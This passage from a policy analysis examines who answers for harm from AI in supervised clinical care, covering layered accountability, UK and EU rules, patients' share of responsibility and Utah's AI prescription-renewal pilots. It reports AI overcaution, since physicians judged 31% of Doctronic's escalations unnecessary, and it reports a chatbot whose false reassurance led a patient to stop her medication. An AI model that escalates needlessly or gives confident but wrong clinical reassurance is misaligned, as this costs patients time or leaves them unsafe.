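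| Clinic | The choice of programme, who reads the conversations and when, and staffing for alerts | Test the programme locally and have someone look for the warnings it misses | Local test results, a rota with the readers' names, and regular audits |
| Psychiatrist | Her judgement about this patient and her use of the weekly summary | Decide whether the programme suits him, compare the summary with what she knows and ask for more information if she needs it | Her notes, with reasons, and any requests she made to the clinic |
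| On-call clinician | The response to an alert | Respond within the agreed time | A log of alerts and response times |
| Regulator | Whether and on what terms the developer may sell the programme | Classify the programme by what it does, however the developer advertises it, and follow up reports of harm | The classification decision and a file of incidents and responses |

With these records, an inquiry could examine more than whether the psychiatrist read her summary. Giving away possessions is a widely known warning sign of suicide, so the developer should have tested whether the programme detected it. If the developer ran that test and told the clinic that the programme missed one such message in ten, the clinic would bear much of the responsibility because nobody there read the conversations. If the developer knew the figure but withheld it, the developer would bear more of the responsibility.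 The on-call clinician would bear none, because they received no alert.

The layers are harder to separate than they look in the table. Suppose that a lower threshold would halve the number of missed warnings but raise the number of alerts from five a night to fifty. This would make patients safer only if the clinic had enough staff to answer fifty alerts. The developer therefore needs to know the clinic's staffing to choose a good threshold, and the clinic needs to know the threshold to plan its staffing. A physician in the Texas focus groups run by Ulizio and colleagues similarly said that, with risk scores, someone has to define the threshold, decide what to do when a patient crosses it and settle how often they are willing to be wrong. Another participant described clinicians clicking past a sepsis alert that they had stopped trusting.

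Madeira and colleagues accept that the boundaries are not absolute. The developer and the clinic would probably have to decide on a threshold together and both sign the decision.

Local testing is also difficult for a small clinic. Ten real warnings in a year would be too few to tell reliably whether a programme misses one in twenty or one in five. Madeira and colleagues suggest that smaller services may need regional help with testing and shared expertise in buying systems. They present the model as a proposal, not as established European law, and want researchers to study how it affects paperwork, trust and patients' outcomes.

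### Rules that divide the duties in advance

England already divides some of these duties before anyone is harmed. The NHS safety standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log of the ways the system could harm patients and the measures taken against them, and write a safety case with the evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

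For the chat programme, the developer's hazard log should include the programme's failure to recognise a suicidal message. The developer could reduce this risk through testing and tell the clinic what it must do about the remaining risk, such as having a clinician read every conversation within a day. The clinic's log should include hazards from its own arrangements, such as the week-long gap between summaries. If the clinic decided against daily reading, its safety case would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. An inquiry could then question the two safety officers about decisions they had made before the man wrote his message.

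These standards are older than today's conversational AI. A hazard log works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is difficult for a programme that answers whatever a patient writes. The manufacturer must also reassess the risks when it modifies its system, but a chat programme may run on another company's language model, whose behaviour can change when that company updates it.

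The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems, which generally include AI used as a medical device or as a safety component of one. The provider must manage risks, govern the data the system uses, document the system, ensure that it keeps logs and give the deployer the information the deployer needs. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and suspend use.

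A psychiatrist who receives only a weekly summary could do very little of this. The Act would give her a reason to ask the clinic for better access, and would give the clinic a reason to ask the developer for it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Madeira and colleagues also stress that the Act is mainly preventive. It sets duties for providers and deployers but does not settle who must pay when a patient is harmed.

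### The UK National Commission's recommendations

Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission considered accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern AI, as well as device approval. Early in their work, the commissioners discussed medical device regulation, clinical safety standards and professional regulation as existing sources of assurance, but the National AI Commission's minutes record their agreement that unclear liability was still a significant obstacle to adoption.

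In every group that responded to the call for evidence, between 77% and 88% thought that the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Patient Safety Learning lists among the findings that responsibility should be shared across the system, with every individual and institution understanding its own role. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the agreement between groups with opposing interests is still notable.

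The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, it contains 44 recommendations, eleven of them about responsibility across the health system and the safe management of AI. They propose a shared-responsibility model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Healthcare providers should train their staff, and government health departments should define what a well-prepared organisation looks like.

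In Recommendation 28, the Commission says that when a manufacturer sells an AI product to a healthcare provider, their contract should state which risk controls and regulatory commitments each is responsible for. The Commission's reason, quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, is that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients can obtain redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

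The Commission recommends more scrutiny of manufacturers after a sale, including continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the law. HTN reports that manufacturers have put many of their own products in the lowest risk class, and the Commission thinks some of these may need outside scrutiny before use. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to look up a device's safety information, including any adverse incidents.

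Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, welcomed the report's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. But its deputy medical director, quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. Medical Protection has a financial interest in that change because it covers claims against doctors. Developers also want clarity, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Members of the technology trade body told the MHRA that unclear liability creates a climate of fear for developers and for the organisations that use their products.

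The BACP, a professional body for counsellors, says that much of the report is about physical health but that it has clear implications for therapy. It argues that AI should never obscure who is responsible for a decision. This standard is hard for a chat programme to meet, because a patient who writes to it at night may not know whether anyone will read the message or who that would be.

Contracts are a sensible place to divide duties, but the clinician and the patient do not sign them. Lawton and colleagues warn that a developer may use its contract to exclude clinicians' right to recover part of the damages from it. A contract can therefore create a liability sink as well as prevent one. A large hospital group might be able to refuse such a term, but a small psychiatric clinic that needs the software might not. Recommendation 28 would protect clinicians better if the government also set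 minimum terms. The Commission's role is only advisory, and on publication the government and the MHRA promised a formal response later.

### The objection that nobody would be answerable

Critics think that responsibility shared among several parties can end up belonging to none of them. Participants in the focus groups that Ulizio and colleagues held in Texas in 2025 disagreed about this. The quoted exchanges on accountability come from a group of eight people: two care providers, two developers, two patient advocates, an ethicist and a policy expert.

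One provider argued for shared accountability using the example of a health system that installs a model and forgets about it. Six months later the model breaks, and clinicians start prescribing the wrong treatment. The provider thought the organisation should answer for failing to monitor the model. Others thought providers should bear more of the responsibility because AI only supports decisions that providers make. Some worried that patients would not know who was responsible for their care, and some worried that providers would catch fewer mistakes if they were not held accountable for those mistakes. The ethicist argued that if the provider is not responsible, the AI must be, which raises questions that are not yet being discussed. One clinician found it unproductive to look for someone to blame and wanted systems that prevent errors.

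The discussion shows which arguments people in the field find persuasive, but the group was too small to show how common each opinion is. The ethicist's argument leaves out the developer and the care organisation, both of which can have duties and answer for them. The worry about incentives applies to developers as much as to providers, since a company that never has to answer for missed warnings has less reason to look for them. Under layered accountability, clinicians would also have a reason to check, because they would remain answerable for their own judgement.

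The worry about patients is more serious, because each party could refer the man's family to the next. Supporters of the shared model reply that duties must be assigned by name in advance. Madeira and colleagues argue that layering responsibility does not dilute it, because each failure falls to the party that had most control over it. For the chat programme, the clinic could name the clinician who reads each day's conversations and a deputy for when she is away. The developer could name the person who must explain a missed alert and set a deadline for the explanation.

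The clinic could also name one senior person to answer the family's questions. This would address much of the FSMB's case for a single answerable clinician without assuming that person was at fault. She would need a contractual right to the developer's logs and test results, or she could tell the family only what the clinic already knew.

No list of who is responsible for each task will be complete. For example, the developer and the clinic may both fail to foresee that someone should read messages just below the alert threshold, and so assign nobody to do it. A default rule could help by leaving any unassigned task with the clinic, which decided to use the programme and could have waited until the arrangements were complete. The rule would not apply to risks that the developer knew about and did not disclose.

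## The view that patients can hold part of the responsibility

Madeira and colleagues' model of layered accountability has no layer for the patient. Yet the man in the missed-warning case was the only person who knew what his message meant, and he could have pressed a button to call a human. Some patients think they share responsibility for their own safety, and participatory medicine offers the best argument for this view.

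### The case from participatory medicine

In participatory medicine, patients and clinicians work as partners. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, writes that this approach treats patients as knowledgeable people who share in decisions, not as passive recipients of expertise.

Patients know things that nobody else in supervised digital care knows. A patient may know that her dizziness began two days after a dose change, or that the programme has recorded a medicine she stopped taking in spring. She takes part in every conversation, while a clinician who reviews a sample may read one in twenty. She can also refuse or correct a recommendation, or ask for a human, before anyone else has seen the recommendation.

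Some patients may tell a programme things they would keep from a clinician. Grohol cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, although they knew it was a computer.

Another argument for giving patients some responsibility is that it respects them. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2026), in *The Agony of Opacity*, point out that institutions have often taken decisions away from people in severe distress and that movements of mental health service users have objected to this. A clinic that gives its patients no responsibility may end up making all their decisions for them.

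### What a patient may have to do

"Sharing responsibility" can mean several different tasks, and some are much harder than others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Task | What the patient needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions accurately | To know the answer, understand the question and feel safe giving it | A patient leaves out his drinking because he doesn't know who reads the answers |
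| Report side effects | To notice a change and suspect the treatment | A patient takes restlessness caused by a new drug for her usual anxiety |
| Read warnings | To read well, remember the warning and see that it applies | A patient accepts the warning at sign-up and needs it eight months later |
| Correct mistakes | To see what the system recorded and recognise the error | The man in the missed-warning case never sees the summary that calls him more organised |
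| Refuse a recommendation | To have a real alternative and the confidence to disagree | A patient who refuses must wait two months for an appointment |
| Ask for a human | To know that this is possible, judge that it is necessary and want the help | A patient fears that asking will put him in hospital |

Patients are probably better at correcting mistakes about their own lives than mistakes about medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople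 with an average age of about 25 are a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect, because a patient has to know the right dose to notice a wrong one.

### What cardiology patients thought

For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, published in October 2026, researchers in Utrecht interviewed 20 patients and 11 cardiologists about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Two of the cardiologists were still in training. The patients had an average age of 60 and had gone to an outpatient clinic with chest discomfort. The online interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021 and lasted about an hour each.

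Eleven of the 20 patients and ten of the 11 cardiologists thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. But seven patients said that patients are responsible for giving accurate information. One of them asked how a doctor could know whether the blood pressure readings a patient writes down are true. Three patients thought that the clinician should answer for the algorithm's errors, but that the patient makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Seven cardiologists described a role for patients in shared decisions but did not call it responsibility.

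Some patients voluntarily accept a duty, mainly to answer questions accurately. The interviews do not support expecting patients to catch the system's errors. ARGUS does not interact with patients, and a cardiologist would explain its result to them. Twelve of the 20 interviewees had no experience of medical AI or similar digital systems, and all the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. The researchers advise caution about assigning responsibility to patients, and even more caution about blaming them.

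### How well people use a chatbot's advice

A patient deciding whether to ask for a human has to judge how urgent the problem is. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people make that judgement. No clinician supervised the models, but the participants' task was similar to the patient's.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.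 Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

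In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

Many users also left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The users' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so users were not good at picking out the correct suggestions. Two users seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident".

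Not all of this was the users' fault. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes two people who reported the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room. Even if patients have a duty to give accurate information, they can't reasonably be expected to choose the adjective that gets the right advice.

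Patients may still be useful as a check, since some users noticed a model's mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out invented scenarios, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. But people underestimated urgency whether or not they had a model to help, which should worry a clinic that relies on patients to ask for a human.

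It should also test its escalation button with real people. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right response in 57.3% of cases, more often than the human participants did, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

### Purpose-built tools and newer models

A programme that presents the right questions makes the patient's task easier, because the patient no longer has to know which symptoms matter. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of such a tool by Cotte and colleagues. After using it, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate decisions about seeking care. A clinic's programme could work in the same way, but the evidence on such tools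 in primary care is still thin. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, all of rule-based tools that used no machine learning.

The models that Bean and colleagues tested are also old. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of ChatGPT tested. The company says its current models answer health questions significantly better and make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. But in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who worked on the experiment says triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

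Better interviewing could help settle this. More medical knowledge would not be enough, since the 2024 models already recognised the conditions well when they worked alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that researchers usually test models on cases that are already organised, while real patients start with a worry and a jumble of details. The paper therefore examines whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and leaves a handover that a supervising clinician could use.

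No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with people using 2026 models. Most of the newer studies test models without human users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, for example, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers to questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested underestimated the urgency of some cases. A larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared people using an AI chatbot with people using internet search. It had 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, but the university does not seem to have published the results. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages.

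### How illness changes what a patient can do

The participants in Oxford were not ill with the conditions they described. In mental health care, a patient's illness can take away the abilities they need to ask for help.

Someone with severe depression may think that nothing will help, or that other people have better things to do. Someone with psychosis may not believe they are ill, and may take the programme's replies as confirmation. Pendse and colleagues describe a woman who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she did not have schizophrenia. They also cite research showing that people in distress struggle to take in new information and jump to conclusions more easily. People in acute distress more readily treat what they hear as fact and as an instruction to follow, particularly when it seems to come from an authority.

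Low literacy affects warnings most, because a patient who struggles with a page of text will get little from a longer warning. Dependence is harder to see. A patient who relies on the programme for comfort may not want to hear that it is wrong. Another may have no other way to renew a prescription and worry about losing access if they complain. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) argue in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* that it is neither fair nor effective to expect individuals to resist systems that companies designed to encourage reliance. They are writing about chatbots with no clinician involved, but a clinic's programme can be just as friendly and as available at night.

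Illness therefore makes the patient a less independent check than the clinic might assume. Suppose a programme misses 10 of every 100 suicide warnings, and the clinic expects half of those patients to ask for a human. Five would go without help. If the patients are so unwell that only one in ten asks, nine would. The clinic could easily overlook this difference if it had measured how often patients used the button to ask for a human in ordinary weeks.

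People with mental illness can still hold some responsibility. The man in the missed-warning case may have reported side effects well for months before the Tuesday when he could not ask for help. Pendse and colleagues suggest using such periods to prepare for a crisis, as patients do when they write an advance directive setting out how they want others to treat them. A programme could ask for something similar at the start. The man could have listed signs that he was getting worse, such as giving things away, and named a person to contact. He would then have done his part while he was able to, and the clinic and the developer would have had to make sure that the programme acted on it.

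### Why notice and consent are not enough

In *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming law article, Pelled and Tavory reject the defence a clinic might offer that its patients knew they were talking to a machine, agreed to it and could have asked for a human. Pelled explains in Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* that AI regulation usually treats patients as independent holders of rights and gives them notice, privacy, transparency, a human somewhere in the process and a remedy after harm. Pelled and Tavory consider these safeguards necessary, but patients are often anxious, confused or impaired, and they depend on other people's judgement.

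An AI system that talks to patients also reassures them, monitors their symptoms and can affect whether they look for human help at all. Pelled and Tavory therefore want the law to take into account whether a worried patient has a reliable route to a human, whether it is clear who is responsible when the advice is wrong or too reassuring, and whether the system has quietly moved work from clinicians to patients and their families. This happened in the missed-warning case, where the clinic left it to a suicidal man, who had just received a friendly reply, to notice that the programme had misunderstood him.

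Pelled and Tavory think AI could improve consent by adapting explanations to a patient's language and literacy and answering questions over time, but they fear it will become "a better interface for transferring responsibility to the patient". Current practice gives some grounds for this fear. Grohol describes the consent terms of most chatbots as long and full of legal language, and argues that patients who have not been properly informed can't be real participants in their care. Although Grohol supports participatory medicine, this argument makes the patient's share of responsibility depend on what the clinic and the developer have done first.

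Pendse and colleagues go further and argue that people in severe distress need more explanation than other users. They want users to understand how a reply was produced and what the limits of the help are, and they want the system to encourage users to think about a reply before acting on it. Psychotherapists do some of this in the first session, when they explain their role, the limits of confidentiality and what a client can do if the therapy isn't helping. The clinic's programme could have told the man, in two sentences, that no clinician would read his messages that night and that the button would reach a clinician who was awake.

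But distress also makes explanations harder to absorb. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that extra information can overwhelm people or put them off seeking support, and that it may make a wrong answer more convincing. They have not tested their proposals on patients, and a review they cite found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI had tested with people whether the explanations worked. A short explanation before a crisis, repeated when needed, seems more promising than a long one during it.

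### A right to ask, a duty to ask and legal fault

A patient can have a right to ask for a human without having a moral duty to use it, and a patient who does have that duty can fail in it without being legally at fault. Discussions of the patient's role often don't distinguish between the right, the moral duty and legal fault.

The right to ask for a human has the widest support. Utah's prescription pilot lets patients do so at any time, and the reliable route to a human that Pelled and Tavory call for would make the right effective. Participatory medicine also supports it, because it treats patients as partners, and partners must be able to object. Patients lose nothing if they don't use the right, and the clinic must have somebody there to answer if they do.

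Support for a moral duty is narrower. The seven cardiology patients accepted a duty to give accurate information, which is different from a duty to ask for a human. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 experts about AI tools that people use without a clinician. The experts compared some of these tools to nutritional supplements, which promise little. Most thought that adults who use such a tool are responsible for their own choices, including overuse, if its makers have informed them honestly. Others had reservations, and one doubted that warnings would change much, since people eat crisps despite the nutrition label. For tools that resemble primary care, the experts held the makers responsible for care and referral. A clinic's programme that promises to alert a clinician is much more like primary care than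 like a supplement.

Patients plausibly still have a moral duty to ask for a human in some cases. A patient who is well, knows about the button and notices that the programme has recorded the wrong dose ought to tell somebody. Such a patient meets both of Smith and colleagues' conditions for blame, which are freedom to act otherwise and foreseeable consequences. The suicidal man probably met neither. He may not have been able to ask, and he could not tell from the programme's cheerful reply that it had failed to send an alert.

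None of these sources supports finding patients legally at fault. The cardiology patients talked about responsibility in general, Cooper and colleagues' experts discussed the design of tools, and Pelled and Tavory object to using consent to move responsibility onto patients. Whether a court could reduce a patient's damages because he did not press a button depends on the law where he lives.

The man had also told the programme truthfully what he was doing and why, which was the one thing the cardiology patients thought a patient should do.

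## The view that human review can be reduced in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

Another view is that clinicians should reduce their review of an AI system in stages. They would first review every decision before it takes effect, then review decisions afterwards, and finally review only a sample. The system would move to each looser stage by performing well in the stricter one, much as a trainee doctor earns autonomy. Utah is testing this approach with patients. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions there, under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing.

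### The case for earned autonomy

The argument starts from a shortage of clinicians. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A patient who has run out of refills may wait weeks for an appointment and stop taking the medicine in the meantime. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. But that friction includes the price of the medicine, which faster renewals don't lower, and nobody knows how many of these deaths AI renewals could prevent.

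Renewal is a sensible task to start with. A doctor has already chosen the medicine and the dose, and the system has only to decide whether to continue them or ask a physician. The decision also leaves a record that somebody can check, which is harder to arrange for a conversation at night. And human renewals are often less careful than people imagine. Doctronic points out in its proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. (All the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite its title.)

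Supporters of earned autonomy would base the amount of review on a system's measured performance, while the FSMB holds the physician responsible however well the tool performs. A staged trial is one way to find out whether AI systems do become better than physicians at some decisions. If they do, permanent review of every case would use up scarce time and might introduce errors.

Doctronic had limited evidence at the start. In a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, its system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders were among the study's authors. Assessing a new sore throat is also a different task from renewing a prescription for a blood-pressure drug that someone has taken for years.

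Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A licensing scheme for AI systems could copy the one for doctors, with an examination, a period of supervised practice, a defined scope and the threat of suspension. Suspension would cut off the developer's income, which licensing boards can't do now.

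Because developers update their systems, a licence for an AI system would have to apply to a particular version, with a new test after each significant change. Washington State's medical commission wants to reserve licences for human beings and would presumably object to licensing AI systems at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an agreement adjusts how one rule applies to one product for a limited time and does not license a company to practise medicine.

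### From the patient's request to the pharmacy

A hypothetical patient wants another 90 days of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines. The service first tells her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If her doctor changed the dose last month, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

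The AI then asks her why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects and symptoms she has, what else she takes, what allergies she has, whether she has been ill and whether she has had the blood tests that are due. If her answers satisfy the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals she must see a clinician. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

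A case can reach a human in three ways. The system must escalate a case automatically when it is too complex, when the information conflicts or when the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can also refer a renewal to a Doctronic physician, and Doctronic must mark each renewal as coming from an AI system so that the pharmacist knows.

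The pharmacist is the most independent of these checks, because the pharmacist does not work for Doctronic and may know about medicines the patient forgot to mention. The automatic rules use only what the system has recorded, and the patient may not know that new dizziness matters. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. The agreement does not require pharmacists to do this, however, and a busy pharmacist may not do it for a renewal that looks routine.

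The agreement also leaves a small gap for patients whom the system can't identify or whose prescriptions it can't read. The system gives them an apology and an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two tablets left needs a clinician, but the agreement doesn't treat this as an escalation unless she asks.

### Patients, prescriptions and groups of medicines

Under the agreement as signed, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

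Later accounts count prescriptions in each group of medicines rather than patients. In January, Becker's Hospital Review, drawing on a report in Politico, described prior review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The office's published answers explain most of the discrepancy. According to them, the parties changed the agreement so that each group of medicines now leaves prior review only after Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved. The office does not date the change, but the January report suggests that Doctronic was already planning on this basis when the service opened.

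(The office describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed text refers to patients. One patient may renew three medicines, so 250 patients could mean a good many more than 250 prescriptions.)

The new rule is much stricter. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, mental health and anticoagulant medicines. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. With a single count for all drugs, allergy tablets and vitamin D could have made up most of the renewals reviewed in advance, and the system might then have renewed blood thinners without prior review after physicians had seen only a few such cases.

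### Who answers for a renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company, though the value of those remedies depends partly on Doctronic's terms of service and insurance. Doctronic must also indemnify the office and the licensing division against claims arising from the pilot.

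This is close to what supporters of shared responsibility want from a developer. The state's position is less satisfactory. It waived the rules that would have prevented the service, approved the list of medicines and decides when physicians may stop reviewing renewals in advance. If it lets them stop too early, it will have contributed to the errors that follow. The state would still owe patients an explanation, even though the indemnity can shift the cost of a lawsuit to Doctronic.

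Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. But the licensing division has agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. This protection applies only if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or with another health care provider.

During prior review this shield probably matters little, because a physician who reads and approves a renewal has done more than lend her name to it. Once renewals go out unread, the shield covers her. That is fair to her, and it prevents one outcome that Lawton and colleagues fear, which is that licensing authorities would punish her for a decision she never saw. But the office tells the public that the name on the prescription provides "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that licensing standards for clinicians are untouched.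 The standards remain in force, but the division has promised not to apply them to a physician for lending her name. A patient could still try to sue the named physician, but could not expect the division to discipline her.

Doctronic also has to explain more to the state than to patients. It must log every decision point, send the state monthly reports with agreement rates and complaints, and report any harm it learns of. It does not have to give patients a medical record of the encounter, as a telehealth provider normally would. If a renewal goes wrong, an investigator could therefore reconstruct what happened more easily than the patient's next doctor could.

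### Legion Health's numerical thresholds

The state's agreement with Doctronic lists the performance measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach. Its agreement with Legion Health, the psychiatry clinic whose pilot also combines prior, retrospective and sampled review, does set figures. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

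It makes sense for the threshold to rise, because a physician can stop a bad renewal during prior review, but during retrospective review the patient may have collected the tablets before anyone notices the mistake.

Legion's agreement also lists the signs, including mania, that require immediate referral to a clinician, and bars the system from renewing benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Doctronic's agreement refers only to "predetermined safety thresholds", which leaves the company to define them.

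The two drug lists overlap, since Doctronic's includes sertraline, fluoxetine and several other antidepressants of the kind that Legion renews. A patient in Utah could go to either company to renew a sertraline prescription, but only one of the agreements lists mania as a reason to stop. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, so this difference could matter to some patients.

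An agreement rate gives a dispute over vitamin D the same weight as a missed sign of mania, so a system could reach 98% agreement and be dangerously wrong in the remaining 2% of cases. Utah's newest agreements address this better by requiring AI systems that diagnose and treat to reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", the conditions under which the system must never proceed.

### Results from the Doctronic pilot

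In May 2026, the state released results from the first five months. According to TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and 69% of the escalations. They judged the other 31% of escalations overcautious.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, of which physicians would accept about 655 and question about 65. They would consider about 87 of the 280 escalations unnecessary. Most unnecessary escalations take up a patient's time but do little other harm, so the 65 questioned renewals matter more for safety.

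In those cases the first physician wanted more information before approving. A second physician then reviewed them and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. Doctronic prefers the resulting figure of 97%, the share of renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate. A second opinion is reasonable because doctors disagree with each other, but only the questioned renewals seem to have received one. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, they might have disagreed with some of those approvals. A procedure that can only raise the agreement rate gives too favourable a result. Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that Legion needs.

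All the physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient had forgotten to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and both physicians would have assessed the renewal without that information.

The second set of figures, which is less favourable to Doctronic, comes from data the company reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians reviewing the company's results for the state had flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

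The service completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or at most 26%, well below the 72% reported in May. The two percentages probably measure different things. Some people will have failed the identity check, asked for a medicine that was not on the list or given up halfway, and their requests may never have reached a recommendation. The gap still matters to the argument about access, because a service that completes about a quarter of its requests relieves doctors of less work than the May figures implied.

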